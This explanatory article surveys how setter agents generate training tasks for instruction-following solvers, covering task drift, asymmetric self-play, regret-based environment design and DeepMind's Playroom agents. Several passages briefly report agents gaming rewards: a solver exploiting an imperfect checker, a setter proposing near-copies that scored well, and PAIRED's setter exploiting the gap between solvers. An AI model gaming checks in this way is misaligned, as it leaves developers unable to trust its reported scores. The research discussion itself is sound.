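# Self-play between a task-setting agent and an instruction-following agent as a source of training tasks

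## Where an instruction-following agent's tasks come from

An instruction-following agent is a program that tries to carry out requests in ordinary language, such as "put the ball close to the box". It may steer a body through a simulated house, type commands at a computer or write an answer. Such agents learn by practicing on a large number of tasks. People can write these tasks, but that takes time and money, so since about 2017 researchers have also built agents that write them. The agent or person that poses a task is the *setter*, and the agent that tries to carry it out is the *solver*. (Papers also call the setter a proposer, a challenger, a creator, a user simulator or Alice.) Researchers often call a training loop between the two "self-play", a name borrowed from programs that learned Go by playing against copies of themselves.

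DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did much of the early work on setters that use language. Its agents lived in a virtual house with furniture and toys, where two players could walk about, pick things up and type messages to each other. The solver's *policy* assigns a probability to each action it could take next, such as stepping forward, grabbing or typing a word, based on what it has seen and read so far. *Behavioural cloning* trains a policy on recordings of people to predict what a human did in the same situation. The solver never acts during this training, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. *Reinforcement learning* lets the solver act, scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Where no program can compute the reward, it can come from a *reward model*, a network trained on human judgements or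 human behaviour to rate how well the solver did.

A *curriculum* is a choice or ordering of training tasks to suit what the learner can currently do. *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (Portelas, Colas et al., 2020) traces the idea to a 1985 program that learned to balance long, light poles before short, heavy ones.

### Why tasks are scarce

A usable task needs a starting situation, an instruction that makes sense there, and a way to judge the result. In the virtual house used in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, the situation is a room with particular objects in particular places. Human setters looked round the room first and took 26 seconds on average to pose a task. The group collected 610,608 short episodes this way, roughly two years of recorded interaction.

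Judging the result can be harder than posing the task. In one episode the setter asked for "the object next to the magenta table", apparently meaning a red toy aeroplane, but the solver lifted a blue keyboard near the same table. The researchers counted it a success, and it is hard to see how a program could have done the same unless someone had foreseen the case. Two years later, to train a reward model for the same project, annotators placed about 5.1 million marks of progress or error on 364,690 episodes, as DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team reported in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

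Tasks are still expensive now that agents train in office software rather than toy rooms. Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI in early 2026, surveyed 18 people who build or buy training tasks for language models. Several put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task and said the main obstacle was keeping quality up while producing more. Much of the expense comes from grading. To train a model to make slide decks, a vendor may build a copy of the slide software and then hire consultants and designers to write down what a good deck looks like, according to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a newsletter article from November 2026.

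*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) covers ways to address the shortage of tasks by getting more out of existing ones, as well as by writing new ones. It cites a result in which training on a single example roughly matched training on 7,500. That result comes from problems with checkable answers and a model already trained on a great deal of text, so a single instruction is unlikely to teach an agent to find its way around a house.

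### One objective, four sources

The solver's training has a compact description. Let *s* be a situation, *g* a task, and *τ* (tau) the course of events when the solver attempts *g* in *s*. Let *R* be the reward, between 0 for failure and 1 for success. The solver's policy π then has the expected reward

$$J_q(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s),\; g \sim q(g \mid s),\; \tau \sim \pi(\tau \mid s, g)}\big[R(s, g, \tau)\big].$$

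The objective is the solver's average score over many attempts. For each attempt, a situation is drawn first, then a task for it from the distribution *q*. Reinforcement learning changes π to raise this average. The setter affects the average only through *q(g | s)*, the probability that it poses task *g* in situation *s*.

Developers want a high score on a slightly different average, *J_h*, which replaces *q* with *h(g | s)*, the distribution of things people would actually ask for in situation *s*. Portelas and colleagues define a curriculum as choosing training tasks freely but measuring success on a distribution of target tasks. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) points out that most curriculum methods take that target distribution as known. But nobody can write down *h*, so developers can only sample from it by putting a person in the situation and seeing what they ask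 for.

With the reward held fixed, the sources of tasks differ only in what they put in the place of *q*.

*Setter replay* uses recorded human tasks. The training program rebuilds a situation from the database and plays back the human setter's actions step by step while the solver acts freely. For each recorded situation, *q* puts all its weight on the request the human made. Every request therefore comes from a person, but the tasks are limited to those recorded, and the replayed setter cannot answer the solver's questions, such as which ball it meant.

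An *imitated setter* is a model *q_φ(g | s)* that learns from the same recordings by behavioural cloning, which adjusts its parameters φ to maximize the probability of the recorded human requests. It can then pose tasks in rooms no person has visited. *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) describes DeepMind's use of both approaches. A developer can also mix them. The 2020 agents spent half their solver training on replayed tasks and half with an imitated setter, which makes *q* the average of two distributions.

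A *prompted setter* is a general language model that is given written directions to produce tasks but isn't trained for the role. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses one to create tasks for agents that work at a computer's command line. The prompt specifies a category of work, a level of complexity and a scenario, such as a data analyst processing files, and the model writes a request like one a person might give an assistant. The pipeline then generates the starting files and the tests that check the outcome. Here *q* covers the situation as well as the instruction, and it reflects what the language model has learned about the requests people make.

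A *difficulty-rewarded setter* learns from the solver's results. In the common form of the reward, which *CompassPlay* (2026) sets out, the solver tries a task *n* times and succeeds *k* times, and the setter receives

$$r(g) = 1 - \frac{k}{n} \quad \text{when } 0 < k < n.$$

A task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns the setter a reward of 0.75, and one that it gets right in seven earns 0.125. A task with no successes earns no reward, since it may have no solution. No part of the formula involves people. The distribution *q* now depends on the solver's current ability, so it shifts whenever the solver improves.

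### Task drift

*Task drift* is the departure of the generated tasks (*q*) from what people want (*h*). Different forms of drift need different remedies.

If a setter asks the solver to "lift the red robot" in a room that has no red robot, the task is *invalid*. Every attempt fails, and reinforcement learning cannot distinguish good behaviour from bad when all attempts at a task get the same score. The wasted computing can be expensive. Barber and Denain quote an estimate of about $2,400 of computing per task from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. Early setters trained to imitate humans often made this error. When the best agent of 2020 named a coloured object, the object was in the room 69% of the time, compared with 87% for human setters. This is a rough measure, because a person may sensibly ask whether there is a train in a room without one, but the gap is wide.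 The usual defence is a *validity gate*, a check that removes broken or unsolvable tasks before the solver trains on them. Gandhi and colleagues gave each candidate task to a strong model, OpenAI's o3, sixteen times and dropped it if every attempt failed. This removed about half of the candidates.

Another setter asks the solver to lift the ball, then the cup, then the duck, and keeps making lifting requests. A person might make any one of these requests, so a validity gate passes them all. But the tasks are too narrow, which only shows when one looks at many of them together. In a theorem-proving experiment in *CompassPlay*, 96% of the eligible theorems that one setter proposed were near-copies of the theorems in its prompts. Its reward measured how far training on the new theorem would push the solver in the same direction as training on the old one, so near-copies scored very well. Human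 setters can become repetitive too. DeepMind gave its human setters written cues, such as to ask for something by its colour, partly to make their requests more varied.

The last setter asks the solver to balance the teapot on the toy train and lay one shoe at each corner of the rug. This task is *unwanted* because nobody would ask for it, although the objects are all there, the arrangement is possible, a camera could confirm it, and it is new enough to pass a test for variety. Unwanted tasks are the hardest form of drift to detect, because this requires knowing what people want, which can't be learned from the room or the rest of the task set. *OMNI* (2023) addresses a related problem by having a language model predict which of the learnable tasks people would find interesting. This approach depends on how well the model's predictions match people's actual interests.

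Drift away from the tasks people ask for is a fault in *q*, and a mistaken checker is a separate fault in *R*. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) addresses the second fault, in which a solver can exploit an imperfect checker and so mislead a setter that relies on the solver's scores. The two faults can occur together, but repairing the checker does not correct the drift.

### How a score can rise while the agent gets no better

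Suppose that 10% of people's requests in the virtual house are for lifting, but the setter asks only for lifting. Before training, the solver succeeds at 40% of lifting tasks and 20% of other tasks. After training, it succeeds at 95% of lifting tasks, and so at 95% of the setter's tasks, but stays at 20% on other tasks. Its success rate on people's requests rises only from 22% to 27.5%, and would not rise if people never asked for lifting.

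The further the setter's task distribution *q* drifts from *h*, the distribution of tasks people give, the less a gain on *q* guarantees on *h*. One measure of this drift is δ, the average over situations of the largest difference between the probabilities that *q* and *h* give to any set of tasks. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the scores *J_q* and *J_h* differ by at most δ. So if the score on a fixed *q* rises by some amount, the score on *h* must rise by at least that amount minus 2δ. With δ at 0.1, a gain of 0.5 on the setter's tasks guarantees a gain of at least 0.3 on people's tasks. With δ at 0.25, the same gain guarantees no improvement on people's tasks.

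Training on generated tasks can still improve an agent's performance on other tasks, though this isn't guaranteed, because skills carry over. In *CompassPlay*, a solver trained on generated programming tasks, with an ordinary difficulty reward for the setter, improved from 40.5% to 47.7% on five mathematics tests. An agent that has learned a hard task can probably also do an easier one that uses similar skills. But skills don't always carry over well. When DeepMind trained agents with programmed rewards on six scripted tasks, such as putting one named object next to another, the agents did well on those tasks but poorly when interacting with people.

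Gandhi and colleagues found a similar gap on command-line tasks. One of their solvers rose from 10.7% to 53.3% on generated tasks it had not seen in training, but only from 2.2% to 3.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a human-built test. Some of the gap arises because the generated tasks were easier. The validity gate kept only tasks that o3 could solve, and o3 solved about half of those on all sixteen attempts, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far stronger agent than the solver, scored 42.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. These figures therefore can't separate the effects of drift and difficulty, but they do show that a score on generated tasks may be a poor guide to a score on human-built ones.

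Rewarding the setter for difficulty makes the solver's success rate even harder to interpret. The setter replaces tasks that the solver has mastered, so the success rate may stay level while the solver improves. The rate may also rise because the setter has become worse at finding hard tasks. Determining whether the solver has improved requires testing it on a fixed set of tasks from outside the self-play loop.

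### Two kinds of self-play

Self-play in Go carries little risk of drift, because a program that plays itself trains on positions from the game it has to be good at. When one player instead sets tasks in ordinary language, self-play no longer ensures that those tasks resemble the ones the other player has to be good at. Researchers also use the term for loops that work quite differently.

In some self-play loops, the setter never learns from the solver's results. DeepMind's team trained a setter to imitate people, froze it, let a solver practise on its requests, and called this a kind of "self-play". In other loops the setter trains alongside the solver, on a reward that depends on how the solver did. *Search Self-play* (2025) makes the same distinction among methods for language models, and objects that a setter which does not learn cannot evolve along with its solver. The objection is fair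 when it comes to difficulty, since a fixed setter may run out of tasks that teach the solver anything. But freezing the setter can help with drift. Its task distribution, *q*, stays fixed, so a developer can measure the distance from human requests once and rely on the figure. A learning setter's *q* changes with every update, and a reward for difficulty does nothing to pull it back towards the distribution of human requests, *h*. With either loop, the developer has to know when generated tasks can stand in for human ones.

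## Setters rewarded for finding what the solver cannot do, 2017–2021

Between 2017 and 2021, several research groups trained setters using only the solver's successes and failures, with no examples of human requests. They were working on a more basic problem than following instructions. In many environments an agent earns a reward only after a long series of correct actions, such as finding a switch, opening a door and walking to a flag, and an agent that starts out acting at random almost never completes the series. A setter can give the agent easier tasks to practise on along the way.

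### Alice and Bob

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, gave one simulated body two policies, called Alice and Bob. Alice sets Bob's task by acting first, then outputs a stop action that gives Bob control of the body. In the "reverse" version, Bob must return the environment to its state before Alice's turn. If Alice opened a door, Bob has to close it. In the "repeat" version, the program resets the environment and Bob must bring it to the state Alice left it in.

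Because Alice sets a task by doing it, the researchers needed neither a language for describing tasks nor a list of possible ones. They also avoided most invalid tasks. In the repeat version, Alice's own run proves that Bob can reach the final state from the starting point. In the reverse version, Bob's task is guaranteed to be possible only where actions can be undone.

Both agents are rewarded by the clock:

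$$R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A), \qquad R_B = -\gamma\, t_B.$$

Here *t_A* is the number of steps Alice takes before stopping, *t_B* is the number Bob needs to finish, and γ scales these rewards to be comparable with those of the target task, the one the researchers ultimately wanted Bob to learn. Suppose γ is 0.01, the value in three of their five experiments. If Alice takes 10 steps and Bob takes 25, Alice receives 0.15 and Bob receives −0.25. Once Bob can do the same task in 10 steps, Alice receives nothing for setting it.

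If Bob runs out of time, the rule sets *t_B* to the episode's length limit minus *t_A*. With a limit of 200 steps, Alice earns 0.01 × (190 − 10) = 1.80 for a 10-step task that Bob fails, but 0.01 × (140 − 60) = 0.80 for a 60-step one. Among the tasks that Bob can't do, Alice therefore earns most from the one that took it the fewest steps. Such a task tends to lie just beyond what Bob has already learned, although the number of steps is only a rough guide to difficulty. As Bob masters these tasks, Alice has to set slightly harder ones, without anyone planning the order.

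In an idealized setting, this game teaches Bob the quickest route between any two states. Sukhbaatar and colleagues assumed a finite number of states, actions with certain outcomes, and players free to switch to any policy. Suppose neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. Alice must then earn no reward, because a positive reward would mean that Bob was slower than Alice on some task and could gain by taking the shorter route. If Bob were slower than necessary between any two states, Alice could earn a reward by proposing that task and taking the shortest route itself, which contradicts the assumption that Alice can't do better.

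Real training changes a policy in small steps, so the argument covers only the tasks that Alice has some chance of proposing. The reward doesn't encourage Alice to propose many, because its average over episodes is highest when Alice keeps setting the single task with the highest reward. In an experiment where the agents controlled a swimming worm, Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that Alice mostly taught Bob to swim in one direction, which is the narrow form of task drift. They suggested training several Alices and penalizing them for behaving alike.

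The loop produced a curriculum. In a small maze with a light switch, a key switch and a door, Alice at first touched nothing, then set tasks that involved one object, and later two and three. A setter that acted at random never set tasks involving more than one. On the target task of gathering apples, the worm learned sooner with self-play than with two leading exploration methods, but reached about the same final score. In a part of StarCraft where the agent had to mine minerals and build soldiers, it reached a higher final score with self-play than with a method that gives a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states.

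The gains depended on how closely Alice's tasks resembled the target task. In the maze, the target task always began in the dark, so Bob had to know how to turn on the light. The researchers varied how often self-play episodes began in the dark. When only 30% did, the reverse version worked well because Alice tended to turn the light off and Bob had to turn it back on. The repeat version did poorly because Bob seldom started in the dark and got little practice with the switch. Changing this one setting in the wrong direction removed most of the benefit, even though Alice's tasks were as solvable as before.

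### Choosing goals without acting them out

A setter that has to act out each task needs a lot of practice of its own. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) instead used a network that outputs a goal directly, such as a point on the floor of a maze. They trained it to produce goals that the current solver reached between 10% and 90% of the time, using a second network that learned to recognize such goals. A simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze learned faster this way than with Alice and Bob, even though the comparison left out Alice's own attempts, which were as numerous as Bob's.

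Florensa and colleagues measured success as the average over all reachable goals, each counted equally. That makes sense for a robot that might have to go anywhere in a maze, but it would make less sense in a furnished room, because nobody would ask for most of the possible furniture arrangements.

In *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions*, Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) pointed out that Alice and Bob only help if the tasks one wants done resemble undoing or repeating what Alice did. They placed a solver in a simulated room of coloured objects and gave it a colour, or a pair of colours, to bring to the centre of its view. If nothing in the room was green, the solver might produce green by carrying a yellow object over to a blue one and looking at the boundary between them. Most colours and pairs were impossible, and the researchers didn't know which.

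Their setter takes random noise *z* and a requested success rate *f*, and outputs a goal *g* = *S*(*z*, *f*). A third network, the judge, learns from the solver's past attempts to predict the solver's chance of reaching any given goal. Training minimizes the sum of three losses.

The validity loss makes the setter more likely to produce goals that the solver has actually reached, whatever it was trying to do. If the solver was looking for something green and ended up facing something purple, purple becomes an example of a possible goal. The weakness is that the setter only learns about goals the solver has reached.

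The *feasibility* loss matches goals to the requested difficulty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feas}} = \mathbb{E}_{z,f}\Big[\big(J(S(z,f)) - \sigma^{-1}(f)\big)^2\Big], \qquad \sigma^{-1}(f) = \ln\frac{f}{1-f}.$$

*J* is the judge's prediction, on the same logarithmic scale as σ⁻¹(*f*). If the program requests a goal with a 25% success rate, the target value is −1.10. A goal that the judge gives a 50% chance has a value of 0, so its loss is about 1.2, while a goal that it gives exactly 25% has no loss. Training draws *f* evenly between 0 and 1, so the setter learns to produce easy goals as well as hard ones.

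The *coverage* loss penalizes the setter for concentrating on a few goals, a penalty that Alice, the 2017 setter, did not have. On the task with pairs of colours, removing any one of the three losses made the solver substantially worse. Some of the losses were unnecessary on simpler tasks.

Racanière and colleagues also varied the room between episodes, so a goal that was possible in one room might be impossible in another. A setter that could observe the room trained a better solver than one that could not, and both trained better solvers than random goals did. But in a harder version of their second environment, a grid where objects combine to make new ones, even the observing setter could not reliably generate feasible goals. Feasibility is much harder to learn when it depends on the situation, as it does for household requests.

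### An early remedy for unwanted tasks

The three losses address invalid and narrow tasks but not unwanted ones, such as training a self-driving car to do flips, an example given by Racanière and colleagues. They therefore added a fourth term for cases where the developer has a sample of the goals that matter. Another network learns to distinguish the setter's goals from those in the sample, and the setter learns to make this harder. They used a Wasserstein discriminator, which still indicates a direction for improvement when the two sets have nothing in common, because a beginner's easy goals may look nothing like the ones the developer has in mind. In the notation of the previous section, the term pulls the setter's distribution *q* towards the distribution of wanted tasks *h*.

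The researchers tested this in the coloured room, using pairs drawn from 12 bright colours as goals. A solver trained only on those pairs learned nothing because it almost never reached one by chance. With a setter that used the three ordinary losses, the solver eventually learned the pairs. With the fourth term added, it learned them much sooner and stayed ahead.

The result was less clear in the grid environment, where the wanted goals involved combining half the objects in the room. The solver could sometimes achieve these goals from the start, so training on them alone gave earlier progress, although training with the targeted setter overtook it later. A curriculum seems worthwhile mainly when an untrained solver cannot achieve the wanted goals. Each comparison used three training runs per method.

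In both environments the researchers chose the target goals themselves and could generate as many as they liked. The experiments therefore show that a setter can be steered towards known goals, but they do not address how to find out what people ask for.

### OpenAI's robot arm

*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger-scale use of Alice and Bob at OpenAI. The aim was to train a single policy for any manipulation task "that a human may request" in a given environment, in this case a simulated robot arm at a table. Alice moved objects about for a fixed number of steps, and the resulting arrangement became Bob's goal. Bob started from the same initial arrangement as Alice, in its own copy of the simulator. An episode could contain up to five goals, each building on the last, so a tower of two blocks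 could lead to a tower of three.

In the 2017 work, self-play supplemented practice on a target task. Here, Bob trained only on Alice's goals, and the researchers then tested it on hand-designed tasks held out from training.

They also simplified Alice's reward. A goal was invalid if no object had moved or if one had fallen off the table. Alice earned 6 points for a valid goal that Bob failed to reach and 1 for a valid goal that Bob reached, but in either case lost 3 points if an object lay outside the area that the arm could reach and the camera could see. Bob earned 1 point for each object within 4 centimetres and about 11 degrees of its target, lost that point if it moved the object away again, and earned 5 more when every object was in place.

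This reward no longer depends on the players' times, so Alice earns the same for any goal Bob fails, whether simple or elaborate. The researchers also tried the older time-based reward and found very similar performance, probably because every goal came with a worked solution, which let Bob learn even from goals far beyond its ability.

That solution was Alice's own sequence of actions. Whenever Bob failed, the researchers relabelled the sequence as if Alice had been aiming for the final arrangement, and trained Bob on it by behavioural cloning, a method that usually copies a person. They left out goals that Bob had solved, because Alice might have reached them by a roundabout route or by accident. They also limited how far one round of imitation could change Bob's policy, since large changes made learning unstable.

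Without imitation, Bob solved none of the held-out tasks. The contest with Alice was not enough on its own to teach him anything useful, at least in this setting. A setter that only describes a task in words gives the solver no demonstration to imitate, so the result doesn't necessarily carry over to setters that use language.

With imitation, Bob learned all four held-out tasks with one or two blocks: pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking. A policy trained directly on a mixture of those tasks made no progress. The researchers also built several curricula by hand, including one that gradually moved the goal further from the starting position. That one taught the robot to push and flip a single block, but even a version combining all their ideas failed to teach lifting or stacking. The team that ran these comparisons favoured self-play, but it had worked on the alternatives for some time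 and tested on the same tasks the alternatives trained on.

The larger experiment used up to ten objects of varied shapes and 256 graphics processors for each of the two policies. Bob could then do many tasks it had never practised, including some with unfamiliar objects. The hand-made tests included laying a table, standing dominoes in a curve and assembling a wooden rainbow. Bob still had difficulty assembling the rainbow, trapping balls between cylinders and building towers of more than three blocks.

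Alice also came up with goals that were not on the researchers' list. It lifted several blocks at once, and it built a tower and steadied it with a joint of the arm. Bob eventually learned to do these things too. Hardly anyone would request such tasks, yet training on a mixture that included them still produced a robot that could lay a table. Odd tasks may do little harm if they practise the same grasping and placing as the tasks people want.

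### Regret

Setters can also choose the whole environment instead of a goal inside it. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained a setter to place the walls, the starting point and the goal of a maze. A setter rewarded only for the solver's failure will wall off the goal, so they added a second solver and rewarded the setter with the *regret*, which is the second solver's score minus the first's. An impossible maze gives both solvers zero, so the setter gets no reward. Quick solutions score higher, so the setter's reward is greatest for the easiest maze that the first solver fails and the second can solve. Solvers trained with this method, called PAIRED, succeeded in 40% of attempts at one maze designed by a person and 18% at another. Solvers trained with a setter rewarded only for their failure succeeded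 in 10% and 0%, and those trained on random mazes solved neither. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, generated mazes at random, trained only on those with the highest estimated regret, and outperformed PAIRED with less than a tenth of the training. In a car-racing game, they found that PAIRED's setter exploited the gap between the two solvers by producing ever simpler tracks that happened to suit the second one. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, later found that the commonly used estimates of regret tracked the solver's success rate instead.

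### Goals without sentences

In almost all of this work, a goal is a state of a simulated world, such as a position, a colour in view, or an arrangement of blocks. A program can check such a goal exactly by measuring a distance, so these researchers needed no reward model. An instruction like "Tidy the table" has no single arrangement to measure against, and two people might disagree about whether a robot had done it. Sukhbaatar and colleagues recognized that having Alice act out its tasks avoided the problems of representing and communicating them. Researchers soon used regret in less physical settings, as in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), and later adapted rewards for difficulty to language models. *GASP* (2026) traces the language-model work back to Alice and Bob.

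Many ordinary requests don't fit the scheme. Answering "What colour is the duck?" doesn't require moving any object, and under OpenAI's rules a goal is invalid if no object has moved. The setter therefore can't pose the question, even if practising it would be useful.

Among these rewards, only the fourth term of Racanière and colleagues represents what a person wants. Otherwise, people's wishes affected the tasks earlier, when the researchers decided what the simulator would contain. Jiang and colleagues warned that their methods can't be expected to prepare an agent for a setting that the simulator's adjustable features don't capture. On a table with a few blocks, most arrangements that a person might care about, such as a stack, are hard to reach. A furnished house offers far more ways for a task to be hard, and a solver's failures don't show which of the hard tasks anyone would ask for.

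## Agents that imitate people setting tasks, 2020–2021

The setters in the previous section learned which tasks were hard for the solver, but almost none of them could learn what people wanted. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group instead recorded pairs of people making requests of each other in a virtual house, trained a network to imitate both partners, and had copies of the network set tasks for one another.

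The researchers trained the agent by imitation first because they wanted it to behave roughly like a cooperative person before people spent time rating it. An untrained agent moves at random and almost never does what it is told. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a rater has to watch about 1,000 episodes to see one success, and the agent learns nothing from ratings that are all negative.

### The language games

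At this stage the virtual house was a single L-shaped room called the Playroom. A program generated a new room for each episode and scattered toys and household objects over the floor and furniture, using 23 kinds of object and ten colours.

Paid contractors played in pairs, one as setter and one as solver. Partners sat apart, so they could communicate only through the game's chat box. They swapped roles every 30 minutes, and the researchers reshuffled the pairs every hour.

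At the start of an episode, the setter saw a written cue made up of a base prompt, such as "Ask the other player to lift something", and sometimes a modifier, such as "Try to refer to objects by colour". The researchers report 24 base prompts, although their appendix spells out only 17, and they used up to ten modifiers. The setter then walked round the room, made up an instruction or question that fitted the cue, and typed it. The solver took 28 seconds on average to respond. The setter ended the episode with a key press once the solver had succeeded or clearly failed, and the program ended it after two minutes if the setter had not.

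The 610,608 episodes contain 320,144 different setter utterances, about one for every two episodes. Rewordings of essentially the same task, such as "lift the red duck" and "please lift the red duck", count as different utterances.

The researchers chose the cues so that certain words and skills would appear in the proportions they wanted. They gave the lifting prompt without a modifier in 49,263 episodes and the prompt to put three or more objects in a row in 14,354. Only 14,582 episodes, about 2%, began with an invitation to ask for any activity. The recordings therefore show what contractors asked for when told what kind of thing to request. People with a robot at home would probably ask for rows of objects less often. A setter that imitated the recordings perfectly would match the contractors' requests, which are only a proxy for *h*, the distribution of things people would ask for unprompted.

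### One network, two roles

A single network learns both roles. It receives a small image of what its body can see, the other player's messages and, if there is one, the cue. Fifteen times a second it chooses how to move, where to look, whether to grab, and whether to output a word from a vocabulary of about 550. Only setters receive a cue, so the network acts as a setter when the cue is present and as a solver when it is blank, with no other signal of its role.

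Training began with behavioural cloning on recordings of both roles. For each recording, the network minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}),$$

where *a_t* is what the person did at moment *t*, *o_{≤t}* is everything the person had seen and read up to then, and θ stands for the network's parameters. If the network gives the person's actual choice a probability of 0.8, that moment adds 0.22 to the loss. If it gives the choice a probability of 0.01, the moment adds 4.6.

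Cloning works poorly for speech, because people in the Playroom typed far less often than they moved. A setter's recording has about 2,000 moments, and the setter sends a message in only one of them. The researchers spread each sentence over several moments, one word at a time, and weighted errors in language 50 times as heavily as errors in movement. Cloning alone still produced very poor language, no matter how long the agents trained.

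The researchers solved most of the problem by adding two prediction tasks to training, which they called auxiliary losses. In the first, the network gets a view of the room and an instruction, and predicts whether the two come from the same episode. This teaches it what words refer to, because a solver told to lift a duck usually ends up looking at a duck. The task helped setters less, because they often mention things on the far side of the room. In the second, the network is given the name of a coloured object, such as a yellow duck, and predicts whether that object is in view. The correct answers came from the simulator's records, which a robot in a real house would not have.

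The researchers also cleaned up the contractors' language before training on it. Their correction table changed "bird" to "duck" and "chopper" to "helicopter", and made most plurals singular. The task-setting agent therefore learned a smaller, plainer vocabulary than the contractors had used.

### A reward for looking human

A solver trained by imitation that walks past the duck and faces a wall may have no example of a person getting out of that position, so one error can lead to another. Letting the solver practise required a reward.

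They used a version of generative adversarial imitation learning, a method that Ho and Ermon had published in 2016. A second network, the *discriminator*, watches about one second of the solver's view together with the setter's instruction. It outputs *D*, its estimate of the probability that the clip comes from a human solver. Its training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{DISC}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\big[\ln D\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[\ln(1-D)\big],$$

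which pushes *D* towards 1 on human clips and towards 0 on the agent's. At each moment *t* the solver receives the reward

$$r_t = -\ln(1 - D_t).$$

The reward is 0.11 for a clip that the discriminator rates as 10% likely to be human, 0.69 at 50%, and 2.30 at 90%. Reinforcement learning then makes the solver's behaviour harder to tell from a person's. The discriminator keeps training on the solver's latest behaviour, so the standard rises as the solver improves. The discriminator counts as a reward model because it learned from human behaviour, although nobody rated anything to train it.

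The clip that the discriminator scores includes the instruction, so the reward depends on whether the solver's behaviour fits the request. In one episode, the setter asked the solver to put the white robot on the bed, and the solver did so. The discriminator gave rewards as the solver found the robot and set it down. When the researchers changed "white" to "red", which matched no robot in the room, and scored the same video again, the discriminator gave little reward.

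But the reward measures how closely the solver resembles a person, not whether it completes the task. In that episode the reward was also high at the start, when the solver stood waiting for its instruction, because waiting agents and waiting people look much alike.

The discriminator also needs a fairly capable solver. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained agents to put a named object on the bed, using 40,498 successful human episodes. Agents trained only on the discriminator's reward learned nothing, and agents trained only by cloning carried objects to the bed seemingly at random. Combining the two methods with the side exercises worked best. OpenAI's robot arm similarly depended on imitation.

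### Interactive training

With a reward in hand, the researchers could let two copies of the network play together. The procedure, which they called interactive training, runs as follows:

1. The program generates a new room, places two copies of the network in it, and gives one of them a cue picked at random.
2. That copy, the setter, looks round the room and types an instruction.
3. The other copy, the solver, tries to carry it out.
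4. The discriminator scores the solver's behaviour moment by moment.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network using the solver's side of the episode only.

Cloning on the human recordings of both roles continues throughout.

The setter gets no reward from the solver's results, so it does not learn to make a request more or less often according to whether the solver does it easily, fails at it or could never have done it. Its tasks therefore do not adapt to the solver, unlike Alice's. Both roles share one network, so the solver's reinforcement learning does change the parameters that the setter uses, but nothing steers those changes towards better tasks. The steady influence on the setter is cloning, which trains it to imitate what the contractors typed.

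The setter no longer provides a curriculum, so if the solver has mastered lifting, the setter will keep asking it to lift things as often as before. But the setter also has no incentive to invent strange requests, and the random cues limit how narrow its requests can become, since it could fill the training with lifting requests only by ignoring them.

### Why the researchers replayed human setters

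At the start of training, the network can hardly speak. When it acts as the setter, it makes garbled requests or asks for things that are not in the room, so the solver practices on instructions it cannot satisfy. The white robot test suggests that the discriminator then gives little reward whatever the solver does, so the practice is wasted.

The remedy was to use setter replay in half of the solver's practice episodes. Each replayed request came from a person who had seen the same room as the solver, so it nearly always made sense, even at the start of training.

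Replay probably helps the discriminator as well. In interactive training, the network writes the instruction for every agent clip, while a person writes the one for every human clip. A discriminator could learn to identify the agent's clips by their odd instructions, regardless of what the solver does. This shortcut works less well when the agent's clips also have human instructions.

The researchers considered replay a helpful but not essential way to warm up the solver. They noted that it would be impractical for a physical robot, since nobody can restore a real kitchen to its exact starting state for each of half a million recordings.

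### How good the setter's requests were

The table gives three scores for each version of the network. Each row adds one ingredient to the row above.

| Training | Coloured objects the setter named that were in the room | Solver's success on human requests | Both roles succeeded in a simulated episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 24.1% | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| + side exercises | 66.0% | 37.3% | 23.6% |
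| + interactive training | 69.1% | 46.8% | 33.9% |
| + setter replay in half the episodes | 68.6% | 57.0% | 39.6% |
| People | 87.0% | over 90% | not applicable |

For the first column, the researchers replayed recorded human episodes to each network, so that it saw exactly what the human setter had seen, and checked its words against the contents of the room. They did not test whether the network could explore a room sensibly by itself. The human score is below 100% partly because people used colour words that the checking program did not recognize.

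Almost all of the setter's improvement came from the side exercises. Interactive training and replay barely changed its score, as expected, because neither method rewards the setter.

The setter's language also resembled the contractors' overall. It used common words about as often as they did, and its requests averaged 5.6 words against their 6.3. These similarities are weak evidence of quality, though, because a version trained without visual input had as varied a vocabulary as the full version, yet the coloured objects it named were in the room only 7.7% of the time. It had learned roughly what people in the Playroom talk about but could not connect this to the room it was in. In the notation of the first section, a setter can match the requests people make overall while getting *h(g | s)*, the requests they make in a particular situation, badly wrong.

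Human raters also judged the setters directly. They watched each episode up to the moment the setter spoke, then decided whether the instruction fitted both the cue and what the setter had seen so far. A setter that asked for a blue teddy bear without having seen one failed, even if the room contained one. The version without vision still succeeded 17.8% of the time, because some requests, such as asking the other player what it is looking at, suit any room.

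### What practice did for the solver

For the second column, raters watched roughly 10,000 episodes per version. The program replayed human setters from recordings held back from training, and the raters marked whether the solver did what the setter asked. Plain cloning succeeded 20.1% of the time and the full method 57.0%.

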